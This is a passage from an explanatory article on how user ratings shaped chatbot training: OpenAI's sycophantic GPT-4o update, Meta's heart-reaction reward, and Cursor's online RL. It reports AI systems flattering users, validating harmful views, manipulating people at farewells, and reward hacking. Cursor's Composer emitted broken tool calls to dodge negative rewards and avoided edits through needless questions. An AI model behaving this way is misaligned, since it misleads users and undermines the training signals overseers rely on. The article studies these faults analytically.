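An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would see flattery rise by about 1.5 percentage points each time and might reasonably accept each change. When the changes are combined, the third adds 21 points because the first two have already removed almost all of the lead that would offset it. This is one way that changes that "looked beneficial individually", as OpenAI put it, could together produce a very sycophantic model.

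### The decision to launch

User approval also affected the outcome after training. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. It then A/B tested these on some users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

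The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI has since described that decision as "the wrong call" and explained that it had weighed positive test results against the subjective doubts of a few experts.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but the employees' version makes the decision to release the update harder to excuse. OpenAI's launch checks did not include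 a test for sycophancy, so anyone who noticed it could offer only their impressions.

The A/B test was poor evidence against those impressions because it measured much the same thing the new reward had trained for. If a company trains a model to earn a thumbs-up and users then give it more of them, the company learns that the training worked but learns little about whether the replies were good.

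An average over all users also hides harm to a few. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At those rates, a test on 10,000 users would include about 7 people in the first group and 15 in the second. A model could seriously harm all of them without noticeably changing the average, and some of them might give it the highest ratings.

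In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that the decision was controversial. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at the company.

The training reward and the launch decision need separate remedies. If OpenAI had listened to its testers, it would not have released HH, but the model would still have been trained on the thumbs reward. Dropping that reward would not have stopped OpenAI from favouring the most agreeable candidate if it still picked the one users liked best. OpenAI's promises of 2 May mostly concern the launch. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a release, based on qualitative evidence even when A/B results look good.

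### Why users' ratings favoured the update

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how people rate this kind of answer. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that, on average, the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often. In 2,000 Reddit forum posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

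The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disagreed with them.

| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined disputes | Live chat about a real conflict |
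|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make repairs | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the same source again. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, and often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". HH won its A/B test on the same kinds of measure, preference and return, but Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would come back and didn't observe whether they did.

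Participants in the live chat rated the model after it had made them more certain that they were right. Their ratings may therefore partly reflect its influence on them, but the experiment can't separate that influence from their enjoyment of being agreed with, because the same replies would produce both.

Cheng and colleagues also compared opposites, a model that endorsed the user and one that disapproved. They had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. An honest adviser who disagrees tactfully might therefore lose fewer points than these figures suggest. A preference of 9 to 15% is far from overwhelming, but it is enough to influence an optimiser that compares millions of replies.

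The users who complained loudly about the praise in April were probably not typical, so their complaints don't necessarily contradict this account. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the company's podcast (OpenAI, 2025) that a small fraction of "power users" had flagged the problem and that many others hadn't noticed it. A reward averaged over all users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives such a minority very little influence.

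### Did the thumbs reward cause it?

In its published explanation, OpenAI calls its assessment early, writes that each of the changes "may have played a part", and describes user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite in the Times, reporting that teams at OpenAI examined the ingredients of HH and traced the problem to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Chen similarly explained on the podcast that OpenAI trains its models to respond in ways that would elicit more thumbs-up, and that balancing this signal badly can make them sycophantic.

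Engineers usually settle such a question with an ablation, in which they retrain the model without one of the changes and compare the results. OpenAI has not published one, and even an ablation might not identify a single cause. In the invented example above, leaving out any one of the thumbs reward, the memory change or the fresher data cuts flattery from 29% to 8%, so each would look like the cause and in a sense would be.

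OpenAI's two explanations also differ on what was new. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a routine part of how it teaches models to apply its principles, and blames the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, it described the thumbs data as an "additional reward signal" that the update had introduced. OpenAI may have long used the ratings in another way, such as filtering training examples, and only made them a separate reward in this update, or the earlier post may have been loosely worded. The discrepancy matters because if thumbs ratings had already served as a reward for years without much trouble, the fault would lie in the weight OpenAI gave them in April, not in using them as a reward.

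The thumbs reward alone cannot easily explain GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. The Times reports that this version, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. OpenAI went back to GG because it did not want to lose that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs reward first appeared in HH, something else had made GG flatter people, possibly raters' preference for agreement or earlier A/B tests. GG's sycophancy also means that the months of disturbing conversations that the Times documents, including nearly 50 mental health crises, cannot be attributed solely to HH, which was live for a few days.

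Memory is the other factor that outsiders have been able to study. For the memory-profile study discussed earlier, Jain and colleagues collected conversations from students at American colleges, who each asked an average of 90 questions of a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini. The researchers then gave five models 10 everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's past conversations, or with a short profile based on those conversations. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

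| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The increases in sycophancy may not come from remembered facts about the user. Long conversations that had nothing to do with the student also raised sycophancy, by 5 to 15 points in three of the models. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the facts about the user. They could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots. OpenAI can test its own, and it reported that memory worsened sycophancy in some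 cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The thumbs reward very probably contributed. OpenAI, which had access to the training runs, named it as a factor, the Times's sources named it independently, and the experiments on people's ratings support this. People outside the company don't know how much it contributed compared with memory, fresher data and whatever had already affected GG, and OpenAI may not know either.

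### Long-term satisfaction as a target

OpenAI's first proposed remedy was to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Someone who is told that a bad business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up today and regret it in six months. Training that took account of the regret would no longer reward the flattery. It would also reward an unwelcome but accurate warning if the user later came to appreciate it.

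A later rating can correct an earlier one only when users find out that the advice was bad and remember where it came from. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister, and it assures him that he was. He never calls her. Six months later he is still convinced, and would still give the conversation a high rating. Cheng and colleagues' participants moved in this direction after a single chat. The man's later rating doesn't correct his earlier one because the advice has shaped his opinion.

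| What follows a flattering reply | Rating at the time | Rating months later | Effect of counting the later rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user loses money and blames the advice | High | Low | Discourages flattery |
| The user loses money and blames bad luck | High | High | Rewards flattery again |
| The user stays convinced of being right in a quarrel | High | High | Rewards having convinced them |
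| The user comes to depend on reassurance | High | High, with frequent visits | Rewards the dependence |

Including users' later reactions in the reward also creates the conditions under which, in Carroll and colleagues' example, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist increased the reward. OpenAI has not given the details that determine whether training would produce such a strategy. A user's satisfaction after three months is hard to trace to one reply among hundreds, so the company may apply long-term measures only to whole versions of a model, in A/B tests, where the pressure toward such strategies is much weaker.

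Satisfaction is also easy to confuse with retention, whether people keep using the product. On the podcast, Turley said that OpenAI does not optimise for time spent but does care about long-term retention, since a user who returns after three months has clearly got something from the product. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, similarly says that the company would rather people did what they came to do and left, but that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

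People often return to a product because it is useful, as they do to a good dictionary, but frequent use of a chatbot is not a reliable sign that a person is doing well. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may simply turn to a chatbot more.

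Fortune (2026) reported in February that a small group of GPT-4o's most devoted users were begging Altman not to shut the model down. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Some of these users had perhaps found real comfort and others a dependence that a friend would worry about, but both would give the model close to full marks on any survey of long-term satisfaction.

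Cheng and colleagues also recommend that developers look beyond short-term satisfaction, but they propose a different target, "long-term social outcomes". A score based on whether the man called his sister would not rise just because he was pleased with himself. Data on such outcomes is much harder to collect, and a company would need to know far more about its users' private lives than most of them would want.

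### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI did not promise in either of its explanations to stop rewarding models for thumbs ratings. Chen described the practice in the present tense on the podcast two months later. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it did not give the method or the weights.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from the same month, describes a countermeasure more specifically. OpenAI took conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, scored the new model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. Users' conversations were therefore a source of training tasks. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users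 and 75% among paying users.

A penalty of this kind can work without removing the thumbs reward. In the worked example with all three changes, a sycophancy score that takes 0.30 points off flattering replies restores honesty's lead to 0.25 and brings flattery back down to 2%. However, users' ratings still favor flattery and would reward any other pleasing habit that the score doesn't measure. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that it was still working out how to measure emotional dependency.

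OpenAI also began using user signals to choose between models. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was at first two models and a router, a program that decides which one answers. OpenAI trained the router continuously on when users switched models, which replies they preferred and how often the answers were correct. This training doesn't change how either model writes. But if one model is more agreeable, the router could learn to send it the questions on which people most want agreement, unless measured correctness outweighs user preference.

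Commercial pressure has pushed OpenAI towards what users like. Many users found GPT-5 cold. The Times reports that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" in December. According to Fortune, OpenAI has said that it considered users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It now lets users choose a friendlier tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth.

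A model can be made warmer without becoming sycophantic again. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from the content, and a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Being told that they had done nothing wrong did sway them. When users select a tone in a menu, OpenAI can also provide it without rewarding the model for anyone's approval. A thumbs-up on a warm and flattering reply doesn't show which quality the user liked, so a model trained on it will learn both.

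## Meta's training on heart reactions

Meta has published how much weight it gave to users' ratings in experiments with its chatbot, Meta AI, which OpenAI has not done for its GPT-4o update. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded versions of the model for replies that users would probably mark with a heart emoji, then tested those versions on real users. The models received more hearts. They also became more cheerful, scored lower for helpfulness and said goodbye to users who weren't ending the conversation.

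### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to attach a heart to it. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and correlated with long-term satisfaction. To check the correlation, they compared users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how heavily they used the chatbot on the first day.

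Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down ratings. If 30% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would mean that about 31.6% stay.

People who already like a product may both give more hearts and stay longer, so the hearts may not be what keeps them. Ten percentage points is also a huge difference when users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The most successful heart-trained model raised that rate by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the same relationship implies that this increase would raise their odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The correlation supports preferring hearts to thumbs-up as a signal, but it gives no reason to expect that training on hearts would keep many more users.

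### Predicting a heart

The researchers built their reward model from Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply and a label s, which was 1 if the reply had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. In a random million messages, only about 1,000 would have hearts, so the researchers oversampled them until they made up 100,000 of the million examples. Training then minimised the average of

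−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)],

where p is the reward model's predicted probability of a heart. The method treats every reply without a heart as a negative example, although most users who like a reply probably just carry on.

In a test on 5,000 later conversations, the reward model scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had seen in live tests in how often users gave hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using such scores to block the release of models that users would like less, but only alongside separate checks on things like factuality, because the scores alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

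However, a model can predict which replies get hearts without identifying which replies deserve them. InstructGPT's raters compared answers to the same prompt, so any effect the prompt had on their mood applied equally to each answer. Hearts come from unrelated conversations, and a reply may get one because of what the user had just said or help they had received several messages earlier.

Han and colleagues tested whether this matters, using Anthropic's comparisons of helpful replies. They kept one random reply from each pair, labelled it as accepted or rejected, and trained a reward model on these single replies. This model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on full pairs. But the test leaves out the main difficulty, which is that some moments in a conversation attract far more hearts than others in Meta's real data. In the test, every prompt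 was equally likely to yield either label because the researchers chose which reply to keep at random.

### Three rewards and three weights

The chatbot was a version of the larger Llama 3 70B. The researchers trained it with the heart model and two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on paid annotators' choices. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

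Meta gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three versions. The heart reward had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" version, so it made up about 9% of the total weight in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one.

Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The heart-reaction rates in the table come from this live test, and the helpfulness and safety results come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts.

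| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Messages that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. They remained rare even in the aggressive version, which received 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The moderate version's gain is less certain. Meta's 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million messages, but the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned whole users to each version, and one user can give many hearts, so the true interval is probably wider and may include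 zero.

Meta reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive version. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 points to every score would make both percentages much smaller without changing any comparison between answers. The differences between scores are more informative. If the scores follow the usual formula for paired comparisons, a gap of 0.07 points means that the helpfulness model gives the baseline's answer about a 52% chance of beating the moderate version's. For the aggressive version, the gap is 0.25 points and the chance is about 56%, which is still a loss in helpfulness but a smaller one than "16%" suggests.

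### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

In one example from the paper, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the aggressive version responds to each of several unclear messages by saying goodbye. Both heart-trained versions ended replies with a follow-up question, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often as the baseline.

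This happened because users often leave a heart at the end of a chat. Someone who has just received help with a cover letter might say thanks and then put a heart on the chatbot's goodbye. The training data records that heart as approval of the goodbye, even though the user meant it for the help with the cover letter. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The reward model therefore learned to score farewells highly, and training made them more common, even in conversations that weren't over.

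The heart model also scored one reply at a time, so when a user left after a premature farewell, the chatbot wasn't penalized for missing hearts it might have earned later. A reward covering the whole conversation would have included that loss.

The goodbyes were the most visible fault, but they probably contributed little to the rise in hearts. The share of messages containing "bye" was about 2 percentage points higher in the aggressive version. If those extra messages had got hearts at twice the usual rate, they would have raised the overall rate only from 0.100% to about 0.102%. Farewells without the word "bye" may have added more. The rest of the rise probably came from the change in tone, since the researchers found the heart-trained replies more positive and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks. Longer replies can't explain the rise, because the aggressive version's replies were 2%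 shorter than the baseline's.

Another team at Meta had the same problem with thumbs-up ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. When the chatbot asked a clarifying question, users often gave the thumbs-up to the final answer instead of the question. A model that predicted thumbs-up ratings therefore favoured long answers over questions. This may also help explain why follow-up questions became rarer in the heart experiment. The team concluded that such models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

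### Approval and engagement are different targets

The heart-trained models closed conversations early, although critics often assume that a chatbot trained on user approval will prolong them. Han and colleagues warn that this kind of reward hacking may raise short-term approval at the expense of long-term engagement.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that rewarded engagement and approval separately on Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters and virtual friends. The chatbot wrote four possible replies, and a reward model chose which one the user would see. When the reward model predicted whether the user would keep talking, conversations became about 50% longer. When it predicted whether the user would give the maximum of four stars, they became about 1% longer, which is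 indistinguishable from no change. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the rating didn't separate good replies from ordinary ones very well.

Even two measures of engagement can diverge. In a 30-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared a reward for continued conversation with a reward for replies that users did not ask the chatbot to regenerate.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
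|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continued conversation made chats longest, but avoiding replies that users rejected did more to bring people back. A company that wants "engagement" therefore has to choose how to measure it, and each measure encourages different behaviour.

A system that maximised conversation length might treat a farewell very differently from Meta's heart-trained models. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such messages increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and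 they worked through curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The study doesn't establish why the apps did this, though training, written instructions or imitation of dramatic fiction could explain it. But users who stay because they are angry would raise a measure of conversation length even if they disapproved of the messages that kept them there.

### Refusals, facts and companionship

The heart model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried to filter these cases out of the training data with a simple safety classifier, but it helped only slightly. They left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to offset the bias.

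The safety reward only partly offset it. On prompts that included deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe answers, the rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both heart-trained versions. Refusals of acceptable requests became slightly less common, which is an improvement, but the paper gives no margins of error for either figure. The introduction's claim that training maintained safety is more favorable than these results support.

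The heart model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. When the researchers read the replies that had received hearts, they found many factual answers that users apparently believed to be correct. A wrong but convincing answer can earn a heart in the same way. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style. That limit is sensible, but the training didn't enforce it, because the heart reward scored the whole reply, including any factual claims. Only the other two rewards could counteract its mistakes.

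Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users had also given many of the hearts in the training data. In role-play, a warmer character may simply be a better one. Relationship support is more worrying because a pleasing reply can affect people who aren't in the conversation. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies raised people's belief that they were in the right about three times as much as their ratings of the replies' quality.

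### Users and raters as judges of what users want

Han and colleagues argue that training on paid raters' judgements optimizes for the wrong thing. Raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, whereas users have their own goals, circumstances and values. A rater may reward a thorough answer when the user wanted reassurance or a joke. In their view, a company that wants to serve its users should learn from users' reactions rather than from an employee's idea of what users want.

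Other research supports part of this. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions writers said they had expressed with those that outside readers saw in the text. Agreement ranged from 0 (no better than chance) to 0.45 (fair), on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found that outside raters of chat transcripts were moderately consistent about accuracy and usefulness, but much less so about rapport and how human the system seemed. Raters who liked one aspect of a conversation also tended to rate the others highly.

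Users also notice practical failures that others miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise replies from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 26% to 53%.

But these advantages come from users' knowledge of their own situation, and a heart conveys very little of it. A heart shows only that one person felt like reacting, while a complaint can specify what went wrong, as in the follow-up messages that other Meta researchers used for training. The people who give hearts also aren't a fair sample of users. If 0.1% of messages receive a heart, and these messages are mostly in emotional conversations, someone who uses the chatbot for tax questions has almost no influence on the reward. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues for asking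 users to choose between two replies, but acknowledges that users have no obligation or incentive to judge consistently.

Users can also mistakenly think that a response they like is good for them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or seeking advice. The model agreed more with the poster's view of events and challenged it less when told to act as a friend, and did the opposite when told to act as a therapist. Ordinary raters found both kinds of response about equally helpful, and they spotted only 60% of the cases in which both clinically trained raters saw the model endorsing the poster's view. The ordinary raters hadn't written the posts, so they are imperfect substitutes for users, but someone in the middle of a quarrel is unlikely to be better at noticing undeserved agreement.

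Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, largely because these users often expressed regret. Users' ratings can warn of harm they recognise, but someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may rate the conversation positively.

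The same study allows a rough comparison between users' ratings and a more conventional reward, though the two results come from different conversations. On prompts designed to tempt a model into such replies, a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither favoured nor discouraged them much. It therefore seems less biased towards them than the users' ratings were.

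### A smaller weight

Han and colleagues' remedy is to try several weightings and keep the weight on hearts modest. They consider the moderate version a healthy balance and report no visible reward hacking in it, but their figures show that it shared faults with the aggressive version. It achieved about a third of that version's gain in hearts, but about three-fifths of its increase in goodbyes. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and they committed about the same number of safety violations. The moderate version's faults were harder to see in a single conversation because it didn't repeat its farewells.

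Giving the heart reward a lower weight reduces how far training moves the model, but doesn't change what is rewarded. The paper also proposes counting the heart reward only when a reply already scores highly for helpfulness. A goodbye to someone who is leaving would pass this test, but a goodbye in response to a greeting should fail. This constraint would probably work better than a weighted mixture, in which enough hearts can compensate for an unhelpful answer. It would still depend on a helpfulness model that may itself score flattery highly.

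Nie and colleagues went further and made annotators' preferences the main reward. They used predictions of thumbs-up ratings and continued conversation only to help choose which replies to fine-tune on. Filtering replies this way is a form of reinforcement learning, so users' reactions still influenced the model, but less. The annotators also ranked replies by how engaging they were, so their preferences were not fully independent of user approval. Meta measured each new version in A/B tests of engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

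### Effects on users that Meta did not measure

The live test in the heart experiment counted heart reactions. Han and colleagues do not report whether users of the different versions returned more often, received less accurate information, became more dependent on the chatbot or changed their beliefs. They also do not report whether people in distress fared worse with a model that asked fewer questions. In one of their examples, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline model asks what is on their mind, while the higher-scoring reply leaves out that question and offers encouragement and a list of resources. Some people would prefer the second reply, but others would take it as a sign that the conversation was over.

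The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can exploit users' existing habits, in this case leaving a heart when they say goodbye. It provides no evidence that the models changed anyone's tastes or singled out vulnerable people, but the researchers didn't look for either. Targeting was possible because both the chatbot and the heart model had access to the preceding conversation, where users may reveal that they are lonely or want reassurance. But the heart model was trained only on past conversations, as in the WildChat experiments, so the new versions of the chatbot could not raise their reward by changing their users.

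## Cursor's continuous training on programmers' responses

Meta trained its chatbot on hearts that users had given to past replies. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, instead releases a model, records how programmers respond to it and retrains it on those responses within hours. Each model therefore helps produce the feedback that trains the next one. Programmers also run the code they receive, so their responses depend partly on whether it works. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and renamed its editor Grok Build in early December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

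### Tab and the value of silence

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model may display a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. When the programmer's next edit can't be predicted from the code, even a perfect model should show nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting.

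GitHub apparently handled this problem with a filter in Copilot, its coding assistant. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. They decided to train Tab itself to hold back poor suggestions.

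In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore increases Tab's expected reward only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. At this threshold, one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones. Engineers can set any other threshold c by giving a reward of 1 − c for an accepted suggestion and −c for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size. Otherwise, Tab could get as much reward for a closing bracket as for a whole function.

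Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the model's weights in the direction given by the average of

reward × ∇ log P(action | code),

where P is the model's probability of taking that action and ∇ gives the direction that makes the action more likely. The average must cover actions by the current model, in the proportions in which it takes them. Suppose an update cures Tab of suggesting an outdated function. Yesterday's data is still full of rejections of that function, so further training on it would keep correcting a fault that has gone, and the data contains nothing about any new fault. Cursor therefore needs on-policy data, which comes from the same version of the model that it is training, and it can get this only by releasing each new version to users. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2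 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Programmers would get about as much help with far fewer interruptions. The reward doesn't reflect cases where Tab showed nothing but the programmer would have welcomed a suggestion, because programmers can't respond to suggestions they never see.

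### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that carries out requests by reading files, editing them and running commands. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated programming tasks, but the person directing the work is much harder to simulate than the computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor also trains Composer on real users' responses.

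Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version. If no test shows a significant decline, Cursor releases it to people who use the editor's automatic model selection. The cycle takes about five hours. The reward is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch of interactions. With older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

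The tests before release check the model without relying on the latest users' reactions. They include CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a set of tasks from the company's own engineers' coding sessions. Cursor also tests code quality and whether the model leaves files alone when the user has only asked a question.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up message. Response times fell by 10.3%, which may account for some of the drop in complaints. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how long an edit had to remain to count. The gains from this one comparison are small, but Cursor can release several versions a day, so it has many chances to add to them.

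### Two ways to avoid a bad score

The training also rewarded two behaviours that Cursor didn't want. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands Composer issues to read a file or use the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't receive a negative reward.

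Training can produce these broken calls without anything like a plan, although Jackson and colleagues call them deliberate. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts less likely. It never discourages broken calls, so they become more common. Tab has the same incentive, since showing nothing earns zero, which is better than showing a suggestion that users will probably reject. Cursor designed the zero-reward option into Tab, but in Composer it came from a rule for cleaning data. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and treating them as failures.

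The second behaviour was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant asking never became worse than editing. The share of replies with edits fell steeply. Engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised. They haven't published the change, but one possible fix would be a small penalty for each unnecessary question.

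Meta's models trained on heart reactions asked fewer follow-up questions than before, whereas Composer asked too many. In both cases, training changed how often the model asked questions, for reasons unrelated to whether it needed the user's answer. Both of Composer's hacks exploited the way Cursor converted people's behaviour into rewards, and neither required Composer to deceive or influence anyone.

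### Do real users expose reward hacking?

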